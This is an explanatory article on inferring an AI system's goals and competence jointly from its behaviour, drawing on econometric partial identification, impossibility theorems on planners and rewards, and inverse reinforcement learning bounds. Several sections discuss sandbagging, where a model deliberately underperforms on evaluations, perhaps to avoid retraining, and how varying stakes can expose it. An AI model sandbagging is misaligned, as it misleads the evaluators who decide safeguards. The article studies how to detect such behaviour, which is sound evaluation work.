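# Bounding an AI system's goals and competence jointly from observed behaviour

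## What it means to bound goals and competence together

An AI system that scores 40% on a test may be unable to score higher, or it may be able to but be pursuing a different goal. The answers can look the same in both cases, but the difference matters to the developer. In the first case, the developer can train the system further or conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous in that domain. In the second, the system has unseen ability and an objective other than the intended one. Bounding goals and competence jointly means working out which combinations of the two fit the observed behaviour, and which added assumptions rule combinations out. The method comes from econometrics, the branch of economics concerned with what can be inferred from data.

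A system's *objective* is what its behaviour is directed at, written as a reward or utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. Its *competence* at a task is how well it would do if it used all its relevant abilities. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives its action in each situation. The *planner* is the map from an objective to a policy, and it contains all the system's skill, error and bias. An observer who watched the system in every situation forever would learn only its policy. For example, a chess program that loses every game could have the objective of winning and a terrible planner, or the objective of losing and a superb one. Theorems on planners and rewards generalise this point.

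Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence and *performance*, which is how a capacity is expressed on one occasion under particular constraints. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a test of whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. A child may fail the test because she misunderstands the wording, and a language model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions show the relevant competence.

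*Just aware enough* (2026) restates a definition that the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed for machine learning in 2024: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". This definition is hard to apply to a failure because the evaluator must already know whether the model tried, and that depends on the model's objective.

What we can infer about a system's goals also depends on what we assume about its competence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must pick whichever pot holds more money, a red one with $100 or a blue one with $101. If it picks red, it may be bad at comparing numbers, or it may prefer red by more than a dollar's worth. Putting $200 in the blue pot helps, because a system with only a mild preference for red would then pick blue. To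 measure such tendencies, the researchers wrote questions easy enough that they could, in effect, assume full competence. Across six families of language models, capabilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone. That is good evidence that both affect a score, but it does not separate their effects on a hard task, where nobody can assume full competence.

### A bound from missing answers

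Introductions to partial identification usually start with an incomplete data set. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, by the economist Charles Manski (2026), derives a bound from the fact that the success rate in a whole population equals the rate among the observed cases times their share, plus the rate among the missing cases times their share. The data supply every term except the rate among the missing cases, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

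Suppose a model returns a complete answer on 80% of the tasks in a test and the run crashes on the other 20%. Half of the complete answers are right. Had every run finished, the success rate would have been

0.5 × 0.8 + m × 0.2,

where m is the unknown success rate on the crashed tasks. Setting m to 0 and then to 1 gives a range from 0.4 to 0.6, and its width is exactly the share of missing answers. These bounds are *sharp*: each value in the range matches some possible m, so nobody can tighten them without more data or more assumptions.

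The range is an *identified set*, which contains all values of the unknowns that fit the stated assumptions and the distribution of the data. Even unlimited data would not rule out any of these values. Econometricians call the unknowns *point identified* if the set has one member and *partially identified* if it has several but still excludes something.

An evaluator who reports 0.5 for this model assumes that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the finished ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that no data of this kind can refute it, because it concerns outcomes that nobody saw. It may still be false, and if runs crash more often on long, difficult tasks, 0.5 is too high.

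Running more tasks would not narrow the range from 0.4 to 0.6, because new tasks would crash at the same rate. It would only reduce sampling error. The 40% of runs that finished with a right answer has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and about half a point with 10,000. Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the full probability distribution of the observations was known and asked what would still be undetermined. This remaining uncertainty is *ambiguity*, a list of possibilities with no credible probabilities attached. Only better data can shrink it, such as results from rerunning the crashed tasks on a bigger machine. Error bars on a benchmark score usually cover only sampling error.

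### Ability times effort

A run in which the model did not try resembles a crashed run, but is worse because, unlike a crash, it is not labelled and looks like any other failure.

Let k be the share of tasks that the model can solve, and let e be the share of those on which it tries. "Tries" means only that it puts its relevant abilities to work on the task. If it solves a task exactly when it can and does try, then

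score = k × e.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes closed-ended tasks, where the system picks an answer from a list, from open-ended ones, where it must produce its own. The formula needs open-ended tasks because, on a four-option test, a model that solved a fifth of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest would also average 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The formula also counts a memorised answer as ability, which Harding and Sharadin would not.

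A score of 0.4 is consistent with any k from 0.4 to 1. The model might be able to solve 40% of the tasks and try on all of them, or be able to solve all of them and try on 40%. These two cases are the ends of a curve of possible pairs, e = 0.4/k. Bounding k and e separately would correctly place each between 0.4 and 1, but the resulting square includes pairs such as (0.9, 0.9), which would have produced a score of 81%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) uses the term "outer region" for a set like this square, which contains the sharp set and possibly other values. Outer regions are often easier to compute, but they can give less useful predictions and are worse at exposing *misspecification*, which here means an error in the assumed link between objective and behaviour.

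The upper end of the range for k is 1 whatever the score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the same asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, where they argue that passing a test sets a lower bound on capability but failing one sets no upper bound. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a type of memory error) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software through which a model works on a task, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt.

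The first evaluators in that story fell short at *elicitation*, the prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's full competence, and nothing suggests that the model was holding back. A low e can therefore have causes other than *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. One could also object that the scaffolding added competence instead of revealing it. That depends on whether "the system" includes the scaffolding, which an evaluator has to decide before k has a definite meaning.

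If we assume the model tries on at least 80% of the tasks it can solve, then k is at most 0.4/0.8, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.5. This range is much narrower than the one without the assumption, and the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. Assuming e = 1 gives k = 0.4 exactly, which is how most people read a benchmark score.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that such readings are inferences that rest on an unstated theory of capability. That theory is usually the oldest one in psychological testing, which treats an observed score as a true score plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. A model that holds back violates the zero-average assumption, because its errors all lower its score and averaging doesn't cancel them.

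It seems unjustified to conclude that a model cannot do a task just because that is the simplest explanation for its failure. Manski considers appeals to Occam's razor in general and finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more often true. An evaluator may have other grounds for thinking a particular model weak, such as the failures of similar models under heavy elicitation, but those grounds are evidence and belong among the stated assumptions. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility applies to them too: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference.

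### A second condition

Suppose the evaluator reruns the test with higher *stakes*, meaning that the system gains or loses more, by its own objective, from doing well or badly. The model and the difficulty of the tasks stay the same, so k does too. The score rises to 0.6.

Since e cannot exceed 1, k must now be at least 0.6. Effort in the first condition was 0.4/k, so it was at most 0.67. Under the earlier assumption, that effort was at least 0.8, which requires k to be at most 0.5. No value of k satisfies both bounds, so the identified set is empty, and the assumption is false if the rest of the set-up holds.

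This inference relies on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that something that varies (here the stakes) affects one unknown but not another. Manski illustrates the general technique with three clinicians, whose patients' records separately bound the probability of survival to 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The first interval is the narrowest but does not affect this result, because the intervals' positions matter as well as their widths. If the intervals had not overlapped, the assumption of equal survival would have been wrong, which Manski states as a formal proposition.

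However, an empty set shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, not which one. The high-stakes prompt might also have contained a useful hint, for example. Then k could have been 0.5 in the first condition, with effort at 0.8, and 0.6 in the second, with full effort. These values fit the observations and are consistent with the assumption about effort. Anyone who wants to attribute the empty set to low effort has to defend the claim that k stayed fixed, and the best defence is a design in which only the stakes change.

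Chance can also make a set empty, so sample size matters when judging whether two sets really don't overlap. If effort in the first condition is at least 0.8, the first score should be at least 0.8 times the second, or 0.48. The observed score of 0.40 falls short by 0.08. With 100 fresh tasks in each condition, the standard error of that shortfall is about 0.06, so chance is still a plausible explanation. With 1,000 tasks in each, the standard error is about 0.02, and chance is no longer plausible.

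Dividing the first score by the second cancels k and gives the exact ratio of the two efforts, 0.4/0.6, so the model tried two-thirds as often in the first condition as in the second. The scores don't determine how often it tried in either condition, because that depends on k. If k = 0.6, the model tried on every task it could solve when the stakes were high, but if k = 1, it tried on only 60% of them.

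To close the gap, the evaluator might assume that the system made full effort in the second condition. Then k = 0.6 exactly, and effort in the first condition was 0.67. These two scores cannot refute that assumption, but a score of 0.7 in a third condition would. Until someone runs a third condition, the evaluator needs some other reason to think the stakes were high enough to elicit full effort. They must be high by the system's own objective, since a bonus it does not value would not increase its effort, but that objective is among the things the evaluator is trying to infer.

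The evaluator would have learned much less from equal scores. If the model had scored 0.4 both times, it might have been trying fully in both conditions or holding back equally in both, and k could again be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. An assumption can survive a test like this without being proven. Evaluators can also add other data, such as pass@k scores, which count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. These data give bounds on different quantities.

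### What a decision needs

A developer seldom needs the exact value of k. Suppose the tasks are cyberattacks, and company policy requires strong safeguards for any model that can carry out at least half of them. The score of 0.6 means the model needs those safeguards, whatever its effort. If the threshold is 0.7, the developer has to rule out only the corner of the set where k is high and effort is low. The developer can do this without proving full effort, by showing that the model tried on at least 86% of the tasks it could solve in the second condition, because 0.6/0.86 is just under 0.7.

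Sometimes the developer must act even though nobody can rule out the corner. Manski treats the identified set as the list of possible states of the world and looks for a choice that does reasonably well in all of them. Suppose using safeguards always loses 6 units, while release without them loses nothing if k is below 0.7 and 10 units otherwise. Under the maximin rule, the developer compares only the worst outcome of each action and uses safeguards, since losing 6 is better than losing 10. Under the minimax-regret rule, the developer compares each action with the best one available in the same state and chooses the action with the smallest maximum shortfall. Safeguards can turn out 6 units worse than the best action and release without them only 4, so the developer releases without safeguards. If safeguards lose only 3 units, the developer uses them under both rules. If the developer can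 exclude every k of 0.7 or more, both rules lead to release without safeguards, because it loses less in every remaining state.

A developer can instead assign probabilities to the pairs in the set and maximise expected value. But the scores depend on k and e only through their product in each condition, so different pairs can predict the same scores. The test doesn't change the relative odds of two such pairs, however many tasks the model attempts.

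## Impossibility theorems on what behaviour alone can show

Ability and effort were single numbers in the examples so far, but the same ambiguity appears in a much more general setting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let the objective be any reward function and the planner any map from reward functions to policies. They were writing about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI infers what people want by watching them. The mathematics doesn't depend on the observed agent being human, so the result also applies to people watching an AI.

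In their set-up, a system moves between states and takes an action in each. A reward function R assigns each combination of state and action a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p turns R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the system's actual policy π when p(R) = π. The observer knows all of π, including what the system would do in states it has never reached, so further observation would add no information. The identified set is the set of compatible pairs.

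Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This holds because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone rules out no objective. It does rule out some combinations of planner and objective, just as a test score rules out some combinations of ability and effort. For example, a program that always loses at chess can't be a perfect planner with the objective of winning.

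This ignorance limits how well anyone acting on the system's behalf, here called the helper, can be sure of doing. The helper's *regret* under a reward function is the gap between what the helper's policy earns and what the best policy would earn. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents with unreliable reward signals, such as a house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If the corruption can take any form, the signal carries no information about the true reward, so the robot is in the same position as the helper. Whatever policy either of them follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

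Suppose a reward function has the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. If the helper's policy earns a total of G, its regret is M − G. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the same policy earns −G and the best achievable total is −m, so the regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The helper can't exclude either reward function, so it can't rule out a regret of at least (M − m)/2.

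The argument holds only if every reward function has a mirror image among the candidates, so an assumption that removes this symmetry can invalidate the bound. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the signal is reliable in certain safe states and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Even then, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to correct for the corruption could come close to the maximum regret.

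### Degenerate pairs in a two-question test

Suppose a model's whole policy is to answer one easy question correctly and one hard question wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce any policy without explaining it. The table applies them to this model and adds the ordinary interpretation, that the model aims to answer correctly but isn't capable enough to get the hard question right.

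| Pair | Reward on the easy question (right / wrong) | Reward on the hard question (right / wrong) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the answer with the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the answer with the lowest reward |
| Weak model | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the highest reward on the easy question, and gets the hard one wrong whatever the reward |

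In the greedy pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the model did and 0 to everything else, so a planner that maximises reward reproduces the behaviour. The anti-greedy pair negates this reward function and uses a planner that minimises reward, which produces the same behaviour.

In this example, the greedy pair also describes a model that sandbags on the hard question. A real sandbagger would presumably have some further aim, such as avoiding retraining, and the pair's reward function would capture only the answers that follow from that aim. An evaluator who rejects the pair because it looks contrived therefore rules out sandbagging, one of the hypotheses the test was meant to examine.

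We can also check the regret bound on this example. The largest possible regret is 4, which occurs when each question has one answer worth 1 and one worth −1 and the helper picks the worse answer both times. A helper who chooses answers deterministically can incur the full regret of 4, since some reward function assigns −1 to exactly those answers. Flipping a coin on each question limits the expected regret to 2, half the maximum, without requiring the helper to observe the model.

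### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Results like these usually no longer apply once we assume that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Manski doubts that assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann grant it and ask which pairs it would favour. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object.

A short program can apply p to R and print the resulting policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can also build each of them from π. The indifferent pair needs only an instruction to ignore the reward and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy pair needs a loop that finds the highest reward and a rule that gives 1 to π's own action. If K is the length of the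 shortest description and c is an allowance for these small programs, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward turns any sensible account of what a system wants into another of about the same length, in which the system wants the exact opposite and its planner works against those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result and the preceding one, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly.

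Reversing both signs matters in practice because the helper tries to promote R, and would do opposite things for R and −R. The reversal is therefore more than a change of notation, such as an engineer minimising a loss instead of maximising a reward, although *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the opposite view some support by arguing that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they stand for. The helper needs to know whether the system's behaviour expresses its preferences or defies them, and the policy alone doesn't determine this.

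The remaining step is the conjecture that any pair a person would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments for it. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how far each decision falls short of the best one, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such detail, because every decision is already optimal under both of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* summarises the case as the claim that preferences and biases together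 contain more information than the full policy.

It isn't clear that these arguments establish the conjecture. They show that a reasonable planner-reward pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy, and the policy of a brain or a large neural network is complex too. For a chess engine that searches ahead and scores positions with a formula, the shortest description of all its moves is probably the search procedure plus the formula, which is close to a reasonable planner and reward. If so, the reasonable pair would have the shortest description, and the degenerate pairs would be a few symbols longer. The conjecture is harder to judge for a language model, because it has no such visible parts.

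Even a few symbols' difference in length could matter. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits shorter is favoured by about 1,000 to 1. The choice of programming language can create or reverse an advantage of that size. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the reasonable pair could have the shortest description of all in a suitably contrived language, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their proofs therefore hold only relative to a language. But choosing a language because it makes the right answer short assumes that answer instead of inferring it from behaviour.

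Other measures of simplicity work little better. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still near the minimum, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring planner and reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows hybrids that are indifferent in some states and greedy in others. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah introduces an earlier version of Armstrong's argument and cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties on complicated models that machine learning uses in practice.

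Simplicity does help once the evaluator fixes the planner. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes work by Orseau and colleagues, who combined a simplicity prior over utility functions with a planner that picks the best action except for occasional random errors. They could then estimate the probability that a system was an agent with a goal and not "just a device". In the two-question test, though, an evaluator who assumed this kind of planner would interpret a consistently wrong answer as intended, and would therefore conclude that every weak model was sandbagging.

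### Why watching more environments doesn't help

Researchers knew of two other ambiguities before this one. The first is in the scale of the reward function. Adding a constant to the function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of preference, so this ambiguity is harmless. The second comes from observing too few environments. A delivery robot that always takes the only road to a depot might value the depot, the road or nothing in particular. If the robot is a perfect planner, we can learn more by building a second road and seeing which one it takes, and observing its behaviour under every possible set of dynamics would leave only the ambiguity of scale.

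That remedy works because it assumes optimal planning in every environment. Without that assumption, we can treat the environment as part of the state, so behaviour across a thousand environments becomes one longer policy, and the same theorem applies. Suppose the evaluator adds a medium question and the model gets it right. We add a line to the indifferent planner and another 1 to the greedy reward function. No answer could have contradicted either pair, because we construct both from whatever the model does. Theorems that gain from several environments assume something about the planner that holds across those environments.

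An evaluator who has seen only part of a model's policy can use new environments to test predictions of its behaviour. After seeing a hundred answers, for example, they can use the next hundred to reject a bad forecast. But every pair of goals and competence that is compatible with the complete policy predicts it perfectly, so the evaluator can't use predictive accuracy to choose between those pairs.

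Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point without theorems in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only imitate them. To do better than they do, an AI needs a model of their mistakes, and the usual standard of predictive accuracy doesn't identify which behaviours are mistakes. Christiano thought simple error models work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

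An evaluator who estimates an AI system's competence faces the same difficulty, and has to decide which failures to remove from the record.

### Normative assumptions

People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they can't have derived from observation alone. These are beliefs about which objectives are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

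In their example, a poker player, Alice, holds a strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. The two objectives are exact opposites in this situation, and calling serves both. In real life we could watch Alice on other occasions, but we would also use normative assumptions to interpret those.

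In the comments on Armstrong's earlier post, one reader argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to identify the right objective. For example, they said, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replied that each such fact rules out some candidates but leaves many that are simpler than the right one, so supplying enough facts to isolate it would amount to writing the objective out by hand. Another comment warned about misspecification. If an AI assumes that people pursue their goals better than chance, but their actions are making a terrible future more likely, it may infer that they want that future.

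The reader's proposal seems more useful for bounding than for Armstrong's purpose, which was to find an objective safe enough for a powerful AI to maximise. An evaluator often needs only to rule out the dangerous part of the identified set. An assumption such as a limit on how irrational the system can be may do that even if it leaves thousands of candidates.

### Known training and perfect copies

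These results still apply to an AI system even though, unlike a person, it can be copied, reset and run on any input by its developer. Running copies in every possible situation yields the complete policy, which *Learning human preferences* calls black-box knowledge, and the theorem holds even when that policy is known. Copies remove sampling error and let an evaluator hold conditions fixed between runs, but they don't separate the planner from the reward.

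Access to the code provides more evidence, and in Alice's case it might settle the matter, because one program would estimate her chances from the cards and another from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variables represent what their names suggest. *Learning human preferences* points out that an observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on two parts of a program. The observer could also shrink both parts until they only pass information along and assign everything else to action selection, which almost recreates the indifferent planner. Assumptions about structure, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, can exclude some of these labellings.

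Armstrong's earlier post describes a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another until the outsider flips it back. The agent may value the first button and be forced by the switch to act against that value, or it may value the second and be able to act on that value only when the switch is flipped. It may also be fully rational, with the switch changing what it values. Even someone who knew the agent's whole program couldn't tell which interpretation is correct.

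The training process is more promising because it provides evidence from outside the policy. A developer who knows that training rewarded correct answers has some reason to think the model aims at them. But a model with a different objective could have earned the same rewards, so the developer still has to assume a link between what training rewarded and what the model came to pursue. This normative assumption is better supported than most assumptions about people, since developers could test it on models deliberately trained towards a known objective. Developers can also train a copy of the model further and see how quickly it improves. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because further training changes the system and the theorem is about observing one fixed policy.

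### How far the answer depends on the observer

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats attributing preferences as a way of looking at a system. This is similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

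Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises that goal predicts its decisions well. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze scores highly. If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. The definition gives the mouse a score of zero in that case, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get. They also ask how an observer could tell whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese or cheese right now. These are different goals, and the observed behaviour may fit all of them.

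Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because many different internal arrangements can serve one goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since it concerns one way of reading the weights of very simple networks, and they acknowledge that the type of classifier may partly explain the result.

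Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on the formal model, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once an evaluator has stated the candidate objectives and the limits on the planner, the system's behaviour determines which pairs of objective and planner are consistent with it, and sometimes none are. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

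An evaluator can still choose a set of candidate objectives that excludes the true one. Abel and Ho review a 2021 theorem about reward functions that depend only on the current state and action. The theorem states that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such function can express. The two-question test gives an example. Suppose a model aims to be consistent, so it accepts being right on both questions or wrong on both, but not a mixture. The rewards for the two consistent policies add up to the sum of all four entries in the reward function, as do the rewards for the two mixed policies, so the consistent policies can't both score higher than both mixed ones. An evaluator who considers only reward functions of this form must attribute the model's behaviour to some other objective or to a flaw in its planner.

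## Theorems that limit how irrational the agent may be

An observer who allows for every possible planner cannot rule out any objective from behaviour. Classical inverse reinforcement learning allows only a planner that always picks an optimal policy for its reward function. The reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal form the *feasible reward set*. Real agents make mistakes, so later theorems replace perfect planning with a *rationality bound*, an assumed limit on how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best behaviour for its true objective.

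*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses a small decision problem in a proof that also shows the effect of loosening this limit. We can restate the problem as a test in which a model answers ten questions. Each right answer is worth θ to the model and each wrong answer is worth 0, where θ is the same for every question and lies between −1 and 1. The model's goal is to answer correctly if θ is positive and incorrectly if θ is negative. Its shortfall is how much less its answers are worth, on average per question, than the best answers would be.

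| Largest allowed shortfall | θ after ten right answers | θ after nine right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 only |
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 1 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.56 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

After ten right answers, loosening the limit gradually admits models that prefer wrong answers and give right ones by mistake. If one of the ten answers is wrong and no error is allowed, only indifference (θ = 0) fits, because a perfect planner with a positive θ would have got every question right and one with a negative θ would have got every question wrong. A small allowance for error restores the natural reading, that the model wants to be right and slipped once. With a limit of 0.05, however, θ can't exceed 0.5, because a model with a higher θ would have lost more than the limit by its one mistake. Limits from 0.1 to just under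 0.9 admit the model that most wants to be right and exclude the one that most wants to be wrong.

In the last column, each θ has exactly one shortfall, which is θ/10 if θ is positive and 0.9 × |θ| if it is negative. These pairs are the identified set for objective and shortfall together, and the rationality bound removes the pairs whose shortfall exceeds it. Knowing a minimum shortfall would also narrow the set. If a model with ten right answers were losing at least 0.05 per question, θ would have to be −0.05 or lower, since a model whose objective favored right answers would have lost nothing.

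No limit excludes θ = 0, because an indifferent agent has no shortfall, whatever it does. One of the degenerate pairs from the impossibility theorem therefore satisfies every rationality bound of this kind. The limit also depends on the unit of reward, since multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every shortfall by 100. Here the range from −1 to 1 sets the unit, while economists who use Afriat's index express the shortfall as a share of a budget.

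In longer tasks, the cost of an action includes whatever it leads to. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, write every reward function in an optimal agent's feasible set as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V at the next state) − ζ(s, a).

V(s) is the total reward that the agent expects from state s onwards, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term, ζ(s, a), is the expected reward the agent would lose by taking action a once in state s and then carrying on as usual. It is zero for actions the agent takes, and zero or more for the others. Any choice of V and ζ works if the rewards stay in the allowed range. Watching an optimal agent therefore shows which actions lose it no reward, but not how much it would lose by taking the others.

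### Adding agents of known suboptimality

Observing a weaker agent can limit how much reward a worse action could lose. In Poiani and colleagues' smallest example, the optimal agent takes action A1 in one state, the weaker agent takes A2, and they behave identically afterwards. The optimal agent's choice implies that the reward for A1 is at least as high as the reward for A2. If we also know that the weaker agent's total reward is within ξ of the optimal total, the reward for A1 can be at most ξ higher. With both rewards between 0 and 1 and ξ = 0.2, this second condition removes 64% of the feasible set by area.

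In general, ζ(s, a) can be at most ξ divided by the product of the probability that the weaker agent takes a in s and the discounted number of times it visits s. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from an action could otherwise be as high as 10. If the weaker agent has ξ = 0.5 and always takes a in s, the limit falls to 0.5 or less. If it takes a only a tenth of the time, the limit may be as high as 5.

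The theorem requires one of the observed agents to be optimal. The weaker agent must sometimes take actions that the optimal one never takes, because a perfect imitator adds no information. Its ξ must also be small enough that some reward function violates it. Estimating the smaller set requires more data, and the number of observations needed can grow as the weaker agent's behaviour becomes more random.

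These conditions may be hard to meet for an AI system, because ξ refers to reward under the optimal agent's objective. Poiani and colleagues have in mind cases such as a racing team, which has some idea how its test drivers compare with its professionals. An evaluator who compared a model with an earlier checkpoint would have to know how well the checkpoint does by the final model's objective, but that objective is what the evaluator wants to find out.

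*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the agent is optimal. Each *demonstrator* (an agent whose behaviour the observer sees) has a declared limit on how far it falls short of optimal. Each limit defines a set of reward functions, and if the limits are correct, the true reward function lies in all of these sets.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink it if its declared limit is below α/n, where n is the number of state-action combinations that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the discounted share of its time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. If n is 20 and α is 0.4, the limit has to be below 0.02. This is less strict than it looks because Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add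 up to 1 over all combinations.

They also bound how wrong the remaining reward functions can be, measured by how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the worst of them. The bound is small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low declared limit. Another theorem needs no good demonstrator, only enough variety among bad ones. For any seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's true shortfall must almost reach its declared limit, and the wrong function must increase the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator. The lead then exceeds the limit, which rules the function out. The limits must therefore be nearly exact as well as true, so someone must know rather precisely how incompetent these demonstrators are.

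Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that fits a single noisy-choice model to all the data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. The researchers also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic tool calls, using demonstrators who each understood one tool. The model ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. In both tests, the researchers built the demonstrators and knew their flaws. When the limits are unknown, they suggest tuning the limits like any other training setting, but this gives up the guarantee.

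A false limit can also go unnoticed. In the example with two levels of stakes, an empty set exposed the false assumption. That can't happen here, because indifference fits every demonstrator and so is always in the intersection. A limit that is too strict can therefore remove the true objective without emptying the set. Kim and colleagues avoid returning indifference by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy. They must therefore assume that the baseline does worse than the demonstrators by the true objective.

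### Testing one objective at a time

In the ten-question test, a single wrong answer shrank a perfect planner's set from the interval [0, 1] to the single value 0. Even after checking all but one of a million answers, an evaluator still wouldn't know which of these sets was correct. Lazzati and colleagues use this fact to prove that any method guaranteed to approximate the feasible set may need at least as many observations as there are states. That is impossible for a driver or a helicopter pilot, whose situation varies continuously.

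They prove the same result for agents with a positive shortfall limit, but in their example the difficulty matters much less. With a limit of 0.05 and a million questions, one wrong answer moves the lower end of the set by about 0.00000005, so checking every answer is necessary only if the set must be known that precisely.

Their alternative is to score reward functions one at a time. The score, which they call *(non)compatibility*, is the agent's shortfall under that reward function. Suppose someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One reward function gives the muffin 0.99 and another gives it 0, while both give the cake 1 and the soup 0. Both lie outside the feasible set because they make the cake the best choice, but their scores are 0.01 and 1. The evaluator sets a threshold and accepts any reward function that scores below it. If the agent's shortfall is known to lie in some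 range, the score is instead the distance between that range and the shortfall under the reward function.

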